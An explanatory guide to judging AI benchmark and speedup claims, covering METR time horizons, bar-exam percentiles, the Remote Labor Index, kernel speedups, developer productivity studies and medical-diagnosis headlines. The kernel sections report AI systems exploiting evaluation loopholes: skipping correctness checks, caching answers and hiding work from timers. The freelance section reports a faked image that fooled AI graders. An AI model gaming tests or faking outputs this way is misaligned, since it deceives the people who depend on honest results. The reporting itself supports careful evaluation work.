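| 15 minutes | 64 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 53 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 40 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 27 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 16 | 20% |

The model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, and a press officer could truthfully quote either. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page explains the curve correctly, but first describes the measure as based on "the longest task that the model can complete". By that description, this model's horizon would be at least four hours, because it passes one in five attempts at four-hour tasks.

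### What a five-hour horizon means

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes. That is how long a person would take to do the work, not how long the model can work alone. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, put this misreading first in METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running for longer doesn't lengthen the horizon either. An agent that solves 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems has still done only one-hour tasks, because 1,000 people could have shared the work.

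The 50% is easy to misread too. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user could therefore find the model dependable or useless, depending on which of these tasks their work resembles. Kwa adds that some tasks aren't worth automating unless the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

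The formula gives the invented model a horizon of 36 seconds at 99% success, but that figure is read off the same curve rather than measured directly. Kwa estimates that a real measurement would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

Task times also depend on who was timed. METR's testers are skilled, with about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without prior context, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might finish a "five-hour" task much sooner.

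The figure also measures performance on one kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes for using a computer by sight. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In some collections of tasks, length may not predict success at all. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which ought to reflect the hours involved, didn't correlate with a model's success rate, and Kwa still didn't know why.

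Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, their instructions are clear, and a program can usually score the answer. AI performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

### How precise the number is

METR published the Opus 4.5 estimate with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The uncertainty is greatest for the strongest models, because METR has few tasks long enough to make them fail. Its expanded January 2026 collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026).

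In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. In METR's March 2026 note, a researcher named Barry then tried other defensible choices on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 hours |
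| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, Barry improved the model's results, yet its 50% horizon got shorter. This happened because the fitted curve puts success on very short tasks close to 100%. A few careless failures on those tasks make the curve's slope gentler, so without them it falls more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon, by contrast, almost doubled to over two hours.

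The adjustment for errors in the human times addresses a familiar statistical problem. The tasks that look longest are likely to be the ones whose lengths METR has overestimated, and they have the most influence on the strongest models' results. Barry estimated that four out of five expert guesses at task length were within a factor of four of the truth. He warned against reading much into the adjusted figures, since the method has to extrapolate to error-free data.

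All five estimates fall inside the official confidence interval, though the last one only just does. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives that interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. A sceptic could quote only Barry's alternatives, most of which shortened the horizon, but other reasonable choices lengthen it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included people's failed attempts at tasks, which METR's averages ignore. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that. Including such attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

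Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a different objection in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for a machine. Tasks that take people longer were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A headline about a model's "ten times longer" horizon should include both lengths.

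### Why METR still trusts the trend

Kwa still stands by the growth rate, which he considers far more important than any one model's horizon. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, and even a large error at one end of the trend changes it little.

GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, which is 180 times as long. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 were only six hours, there would have been 6.5 doublings, or one every 5.4 months, which is only about three weeks longer.

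ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, their speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the trend would be off, but the reanalysis couldn't test for this bias without more data from METR. Kwa mentions his colleague Tom Cunningham's related worry that errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

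Progress has been faster than some careful forecasts predicted. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with 40 hours as a high estimate. By March, Cotra had already concluded from Opus 4.6's 12-hour result that the forecast was much too conservative.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results from METR, published on 20 November. Since May, METR had warned that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its old tasks. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task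 they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Faisal's headline leaves out the kind of work and the success rate, though it does add that AI "still fails the judgment test". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to a research manager's daily work than automatically marked coding problems are, so a work-week horizon doesn't mean a model can replace a researcher for a week.

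A day later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam calculated that the best models in September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the figure for research work at OpenAI and 177 times the figure at Google, which implies real horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. The gap is a good reason not to use a benchmark horizon to predict what a model will do in a particular workplace.

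It doesn't show that METR's chart is wrong. Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a separate index of benchmark scores, and Naam acknowledges that METR's chart measures benchmark performance. Kwa had already reported gaps of up to 100 times between different kinds of work. A stronger challenge is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend suggests. That finding covers four months at one company, so it is too early to say that the two trends have diverged.

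Forecasts that extend the trend years ahead are even less reliable. Kwa points out that in one well-known forecasting model, changing a single assumption about how growth accelerates moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. METR's tasks can't show what a three-year horizon would mean, since none of the tasks Kwa described involve working with a person over several exchanges.

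### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Many people repeated this as the "90th percentile". A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so it depends on the group as well as the score.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 but changed the group of test takers it was compared with. GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile ranking roughly matched figures from February sittings in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score well below test takers in general.

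| People compared with GPT-4 | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | about 90th percentile | not estimated |
| July test takers in Illinois | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last group is the right comparison for a claim that GPT-4 did better than most lawyers. Compared with that group, GPT-4 was about average overall and poor at essays. Martínez had to estimate some of these percentiles from incomplete official data. He also found problems with how the essays had been marked, which cast doubt on the 298 score itself. None of the four rows measures how well GPT-4 would have advised a client.

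The corrected percentiles can also mislead. They describe a model from early 2023, so they aren't good evidence that AI is a mediocre law student now. On METR's software tasks, the horizon has grown from four minutes for GPT-4 to about a 40-hour week, some 600 times as long. This shows how much can change in under four years, but it can't replace a new bar exam result, because software isn't law and METR changed its tasks along the way.

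### Freelance work: from 2.5% to 41.3%

A low score can go out of date even faster. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in a paper of the same name. It measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete to a professional standard. The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

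For claims about freelance work, the index has better construct validity than most tests, because its tasks are jobs that someone paid for. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元), describes the set-up. The 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers on Upwork and covered 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Half the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. An agent received the client's brief and files and had to deliver finished work. Human graders compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

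Manus's score of 2.5% on 240 projects means it completed six, while a score of 41.3% would mean about 99. WIRED reported the 2025 result under the headline *AI Agents Are Terrible Freelance Workers*, which fairly described the agents in the test. A reader could easily restate that as "AI cannot do this work", which drops the date and the systems tested and turns "rarely did" into "can't", even though Manus completed some of the projects.

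Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to only 4.17%, which could have seemed to prove the sceptics right. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. Part of that jump came from adding a second agent to play a demanding client, which opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent faulty work back. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, but Xinzhiyuan reports that Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the remaining 22, still well ahead of the next model's 8.3%.

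The new figure is just as easy to overgeneralize. It would be wrong to say "AI can do 41% of freelance work", because the index doesn't sample all freelance work and the score is for one model at a high-effort setting. In the same comparison, Anthropic reported scores of about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 41.3% score also can't be converted into a time horizon, because Xinzhiyuan reports that the projects that took people longest in this test weren't reliably the hardest for AI.

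Human grading is slow and expensive, so the index's developers tested whether AI could do it. The AI graders ranked the models roughly correctly but gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it got from human graders. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included a faked picture of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model. An AI grader's scores need checking against human grades for the same generation of AI models.

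### When a test stops being informative

Some benchmarks become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in published software, was for a while the standard test of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI said that it had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

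The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, but they don't usefully cancel out. A model that remembers the original fix may pass a check that a correct but different fix would fail, so it can outscore a model that is better at programming. A new record on such a test is therefore weak evidence of progress. A plateau in scores is equally weak evidence that progress has stopped, because the remaining failures may be due to faults in the test.

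### Questions to ask about a score

1. Whose tasks are they? Ask to see a few and compare them with the work that the headline names. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that published the study. None met its standard for employees, including the two at the top of its own index of benchmark scores.

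2. Which people are the comparison? Find out how they were chosen, whether they did the same tasks and how well they knew the work beforehand. For a percentile, ask who else is in the group.

3. What success rate does the claim assume, and over how many attempts? Also ask how a user would spot the failures. A client who receives 100 projects from an agent with a 41% success rate has to check all 100 to find the good ones.

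4. What did it cost? In the July round of the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models $50, because Fable 5 charged more for the same amount of text. The projects were worth about $600 each on average, so even the higher limit was cheap next to a freelancer. It still makes the ranking of the models less equal than it looks.

5. Could the model have seen the tasks in training? Compare its scores on published and unpublished tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% when Barry removed the published ones, mainly because of four machine-learning tasks on which it had improved sharply over Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at that type of problem, in which case a handful of tasks added almost five hours to its horizon.

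## Check whether a faster part makes a faster whole: AI speedup figures

Many claims about AI concern speed rather than scores, such as a company's report that AI made a program run faster or that programmers who use AI finish more work. These figures usually describe one part of a longer job. Amdahl's law limits how much one faster part can speed up the whole, so a reader needs to apply it as well as check the baseline.

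### AlphaEvolve's 23% and 1%

Training a large language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are huge tables of numbers. A kernel is a small routine that does one such operation on a specialised chip. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write variations on a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become starting points for the next round. One target was a kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. This kernel splits a large multiplication into blocks, and its speed depends on how it makes the split. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for splitting than the one Google's engineers had written. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the new rule sped up the kernel by 23% and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

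Together, the two figures reveal roughly how much of the training time the kernel took. If a part with share p becomes k times faster, the whole job gets shorter by

p × (1 − 1/k).

With k = 1.23, the kernel takes about 18.7% less time, so a 1% saving in training time implies that the kernel accounted for about 5% of the original total. Google's 1% is presumably rounded, so the share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. At a share of 5%, even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only 5%.

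Saving 1% is still worthwhile, because a 100-day training run finishes a day sooner. Google DeepMind also reports that another AlphaEvolve program recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve sped up the engineers' work much more than the training run, cutting the time it takes to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up the kernel by 23%, "directly cutting model training times". Readers who aren't told that training time fell by 1% are likely to think it fell by 23%. The company also described AlphaEvolve's new method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices as "faster than any previously published". Google reported that the method needs 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best for matrices of complex numbers. A method with fewer multiplications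 can still take longer to run, because multiplication is only one kind of step.

Some later gains apply to whole jobs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. By Amdahl's law, the parts that AlphaEvolve improved must have taken at least half the original time. Google doesn't say how well Klarna's engineers had tuned their code beforehand, and poorly tuned code has more room for improvement.

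### Sakana AI's 100-times kernels

In February 2025 the startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write faster replacements for operations in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library. The replacements were kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics chips. Import AI (2025) quoted Sakana as claiming "speedups as high as 10—100x". But the abstract of *The AI CUDA Engineer* reported that the system had sped up 186 of 250 tasks, by a median of 1.52 times.

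TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims* described the announcement as a claim that the system could speed up the training of certain AI models by up to 100 times. A 100-fold speedup would require the improved kernels to have taken up at least 99% of the original training time.

The kernel figures themselves soon proved unreliable. One user who tried Sakana's code measured a threefold slowdown, according to *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found an error in the test code and pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results. Within days, Sakana admitted in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

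Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common trick in which the kernel does nothing. The test program has already calculated the right answer with PyTorch, and that answer is still in the chip's memory. If the test program then reads the kernel's output from the same place, it gets the right answer and records the kernel as correct and very fast.

In September 2025, Sakana published a rewritten paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, by Lange, Sun and colleagues. Their system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard benchmark. Excluding the tasks with loopholes lowered the average to 1.49 times. Some of the kernels that exploited these loopholes had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster. On a stricter benchmark, which tests each kernel with several kinds of input, the best speedups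 were about 2.5 times.

*EvoEngineer* (2025) reports an outside check of the kernels that Sakana had released. Their median speedup across all tasks was 0.82, so the typical kernel was slower than PyTorch. A rebuilt version of the system, without the loophole, had a median of 1.10 across all tasks and 2.94 across only those where it beat PyTorch. Anyone quoting a "typical" speedup should therefore check whether it includes the failures.

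AI agents have kept finding loopholes. In early runs described in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), speedups sometimes exceeded 1,000x because the kernel stored its answers on the first call and returned them on later calls. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports kernels that hid part of their work from the timer. That benchmark scores each kernel against the fastest speed the hardware allows, and the same limit can be used to check any claimed kernel speedup. If PyTorch already runs an operation at half the hardware's limit, no kernel that does the same work can be more than twice as fast.

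A kernel can beat that limit legitimately by doing less work. One of Sakana's original examples, with a claimed speedup of at least 50x, was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on one diagonal. This only requires multiplying each row of the other matrix by a single number. A kernel that does this will easily beat a program that carries out the full multiplication, but mainly because the slower program does unnecessary work.

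None of this means AI-written kernels are generally fake. A University of Washington team entered a 2026 kernel-writing contest that drew 245 submissions. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that the team took first place in one category and third in another with kernels written entirely by AI agents, with no human edits.

### "AI slows programmers down"

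In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI programming tools, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 programmers in the trial completed 246 tasks on established open-source projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose which tasks each programmer could use AI for. When programmers used AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

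The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. METR found that tasks actually took 19% longer on average with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been slight.

"AI slows programmers down" overgeneralizes this result by dropping the group, the period and the tools, all of which the paper's title mentions. People who know a project well have less to gain from a tool that explains unfamiliar code, and the tools have changed a great deal since then. Experience alone probably doesn't explain the slowdown. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study by Daniotti and colleagues that found a 3.6% rise in productivity by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced users.

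METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. For the original group, METR (2026) estimated "a speedup of -18%". The minus sign means that tasks took 18% less time with AI, which this reference would call a speedup of about 1.2. The confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new programmers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

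METR considers both estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. For example, if a programmer has two ten-hour tasks and AI would cut one to nine hours and the other to two, it would save 45% of the total time. If the programmer keeps the second task out of the trial, researchers measure a saving of 10%.

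METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to take part. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to report how long a task had taken. METR believes the true gain is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger.

People retold the update in opposite ways. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticises posts that presented it as evidence of an 18% productivity boost. At least one blog post claimed that the update had confirmed the 19% slowdown. In a progress report for the same month, METR wrote that its new data suggested recent models cause "material acceleration". That is a firmer claim than the intervals support, though METR went on to explain that the method had become unreliable.

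Asking people directly gives much higher figures. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial in which programmers believed they had been faster but had been slower.

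### Twice the pull requests, 30% more releases

A trial like METR's measures time per task, while most studies of companies count output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it makes it part of the program.

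He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. Their paper contains at least five ratios that someone could accurately quote as the company's gain:

| Ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 1.12 | A developer's monthly pull requests just after starting to use AI, against before |
| 1.46 | The same, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026 |
| 2.09 | Pull requests per active developer in April 2026, against early 2025 |
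| 2.31 | Merged pull requests per engineer, including engineers who had none that month |
| 3.1 | All pull requests at the company, which also had more active developers |

The first two ratios adjust for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Some of the remaining rise may also be due to AI, for example because better models reached everyone at once, but He and colleagues can't tell how much, so they put AI's effect between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. They treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

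People can meet a target like this by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but that doesn't seem to have happened, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Reviewing was the bottleneck, as pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers did more of the reviewing instead. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but as He and colleagues point out, that measure misses many kinds of defect.

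Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed programmers' output further, from writing code to publishing software. Quartz (2026) reports that they combined public data with Microsoft's internal records and covered more than 100,000 developers. The gain shrank as they measured closer to publication. The figures for lines and pull requests come from LeadDev's account of the study.

| Unit | What one unit is | Increase with AI |
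|---|---|---|
| Line of code | One line of a program | 741% |
| Commit | A set of changes that a programmer saves together | 180% |
| Pull request | A change submitted for review | 65% |
| Project | A separate piece of software under development | 50% |
| Release | A version published for people to use | 30% |

Quartz and LeadDev both give a figure of 20% for releases, while the paper's abstract gives 30%. The difference may be because Quartz gives its figure for the latest tools, while the abstract's figure is a cumulative effect. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in new apps in four app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

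They explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless. A standard formula shows how restrictive 0.25 is. If A is the work AI does, H is the human work, and both start at 1 with equal weight, then

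output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If A rises to 2.8, a gain of 180%, and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even if A grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are made up for this example, but the pattern resembles what Demirer and colleagues found. In this model, output can rise much further only if people do more of the remaining work or AI takes it over.

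These results are compatible with METR's slowdown. A programmer who runs three agents at once may wait longer for each task and still finish more tasks in a month. The settings also differ. In He and colleagues' data, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. METR's first trial used only mature projects and ended before most of the company's developers had started using AI heavily. A doubling of pull requests at one company is also compatible with 30% more releases across many, because a release can contain any number of pull requests.

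### How much faster is AI research?

AI companies now use these tools in their own research. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had described how it uses AI to speed up AI development, while its chief scientist said he hoped the industry would slow down. If AI research is accelerating sharply, governments have less time to prepare for the results. The studies of programmers cover only part of that research, though METR considers programmers' productivity an important factor in how fast it moves.

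Suppose a company announces that its agents complete half of their assigned research tasks without help. That rate depends on which tasks the researchers assign.

If agents succeed at 80% of one type of task and 20% of another, their overall success rate is 50% when there are equal numbers of each. If three-quarters of the tasks are the easier type, the rate is 65%, even though the agents haven't improved. A rise over several months could come from researchers learning what agents are good at and giving them more of those tasks.

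A completion rate also isn't a speedup. To get from one to the other, a reader needs to know how much of the researchers' time these tasks used to take, how long it takes to check the results, and how much of a project consists of waiting for experiments to run. The assumptions in this table are invented:

| Assumptions | Speedup of the whole |
|---|---|
| The tasks fill 40% of researchers' time, and agents complete half of them | 1.25 |
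| As above, but checking each task takes a fifth of the time it would take to do | 1.14 |
| As above, but half of a project's total time is spent waiting for experiments | 1.06 |
| Agents complete 90% of the tasks, no checking is needed, and experiments run twice as fast | 1.75 |

The same completion rate can go with a speedup of 1.06 or 1.25. The speedup is larger in the last row, where agents complete nearly all the tasks and the experiments speed up too.

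*Agentic Kernel Optimization* describes a project in which agents wrote kernels while people designed the tests, enforced the rules against cheating and stepped in when progress stalled, usually to suggest a bolder approach or supply a reference the agents had missed. The people didn't review or edit the kernels.

The argument for bottlenecks is that the steps AI hasn't sped up will limit the speed of the whole process. People may still have to choose the questions and check the answers, and experiments may still take weeks on scarce chips. Software development already shows this pattern, with coding activity rising six times as much as releases.

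However, Amdahl's law sets a fixed ceiling on the overall speedup only while the rest of the job stays the same, and each further step that AI takes over raises that ceiling. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review was a bottleneck until automated review took over much of it. AI can also relieve the shortage of computing time, as AlphaEvolve did by shortening the training run. Agents can try many ideas at once, and where a program can reliably score the results, as with kernels, a low success rate per attempt may be enough.

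The two sides mostly disagree about how soon AI will take over the remaining steps, and success rates on separate tasks can't settle that. A more direct measure would be how long comparable research projects take from first idea to confirmed result, reported along with the computing power they used. If AI had doubled the speed of research, that time would have halved.

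## Trace the wording from paper to press release to headline

When a headline claims more than a study found, the wording may have come from a press release, a company blog or the paper's own abstract, though readers tend to blame the reporter. Comparing these texts in order shows where the claim widened, and so whom to ask for a correction.

1. Collect the paper, its abstract, the press release, any company post, the news story and its headline. Note the date of each, because people revise papers and web pages after publication.
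2. Write down the six parts of the result (system, problem class, baseline, measure, settings and date) from the paper's methods and results sections. Don't rely on the abstract, which may already be wider than the study.
3. Copy the exact words that each text uses for each part. "Doctors" and "21 generalist doctors" are different baselines.
4. For each part, mark the first text in which it is missing or different. Treat the headline and first two sentences separately from the rest, since they probably influence readers most.
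5. Look for phrases and mistakes that two texts share. They often reveal which text a writer worked from.
6. Ask whether the missing part would change a reader's conclusion. If it wouldn't, the text is just shorter.

### "Four times" as accurate as doctors

King and Nori (2025) announced MAI-DxO, a medical AI system, on 30 June in a Microsoft blog post, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. MAI-DxO makes one language model play all five doctors on a panel. For example, one doctor lists the most likely diseases and another objects to expensive tests.

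In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested the system on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The system started with a few sentences about a patient, then had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. A second AI model answered from the case file, inventing plausible results for tests that the file didn't cover, and a third graded the diagnosis.

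For comparison, the team recruited 21 British and American doctors with a median of 12 years' experience. All were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. They worked only on the 56 most recent cases, and each completed 36 on average. The researchers told them not to use search engines, AI models or other online sources of medical information.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
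| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model on its own | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, a lower-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO was slightly more than four times as accurate as the doctors at both settings. It spent 19% less than they did at the lower-cost setting but about 140% more at the most accurate one. OpenAI's o3 alone was nearly four times as accurate as the doctors, so Microsoft's own contribution was mainly to cut the cost.

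The version of the paper used here is dated 1 September 2025, so the first reporters may have seen slightly different wording.

| Part | In the paper's methods and results | Where it first goes missing or changes |
|---|---|---|
| System | MAI-DxO running on o3 | Opening of the blog post, which names o3 only further down |
| Problem class | 304 hard cases from one journal, of which the doctors saw 56 | Abstract (the 56); news headlines (the journal and the difficulty) |
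| Baseline | 21 generalist doctors | The paper's introduction, which calls them "experienced physicians" |
| Measure | Share of diagnoses that an AI grader accepted | Abstract, which leaves out the grader |
| Settings | Several cost settings for the AI; no outside help for the doctors | Abstract (the ban on help); opening of the blog post (the difference between settings) |
| Date | 2025 | Still clear in every text |

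Most of the changes happened before any reporter was involved. Some were harmless, such as leaving out that an AI graded the diagnoses. Microsoft's own doctors regraded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the AI on only five.

Mixing up the settings matters more. King and Nori opened their post with "up to 85%" and a rate "more than four times higher" than the doctors', then added that the system was more cost-effective. Each statement is true of some setting, but readers will assume they all describe the same one. Ticong (2025) combined the accuracy and cost claims in a TechRepublic headline, *Microsoft's Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics: 85.5% Accuracy, 20% Cheaper Than Doctors*. The setting that reached 85.5% cost more than twice as much as the doctors.

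One mistake passed from Microsoft's blog post to The Stack. After giving the 85.5% figure for the journal cases, King and Nori wrote that the doctors had averaged 20% "on the same tasks". The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* then reported that the doctors had diagnosed 19.9% of the 304 cases, though they had seen only 56. This error is also harmless, because the AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56 than on the full set. In other ways The Stack was more careful than Microsoft. It reported that all the doctors were generalists, which the blog post doesn't mention, and put the ban on outside help right next to their score.

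Other outlets dropped the problem class from their most prominent lines. eWeek's headline, *The Rise of the AI Doctor* (Ticong, 2025), continued "Microsoft's Model Outperforms Human Physicians", although the article's first sentence limited this to some of the toughest diagnostic challenges. Knobloch's *On the way to medical superintelligence* opened with a system that could diagnose patients "four times more accurately" than human doctors. Fortune (2025) used a similar phrase and wrongly said that Microsoft had trained the system on the American medical licensing exam, which King and Nori had mentioned only as an older way of testing AI. In PYMNTS's later *Microsoft Pushes Toward 'Medical Superintelligence' in Healthcare*, which dates the announcement to "last summer", the claim had become that AI was starting to make more accurate diagnoses than doctors.

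The "four times" figure can't apply to doctors in general. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a system can be four times as accurate as doctors only on a set of cases where doctors are right at most 25% of the time. If the headline were true of ordinary medicine, doctors would misdiagnose at least three-quarters of their patients.

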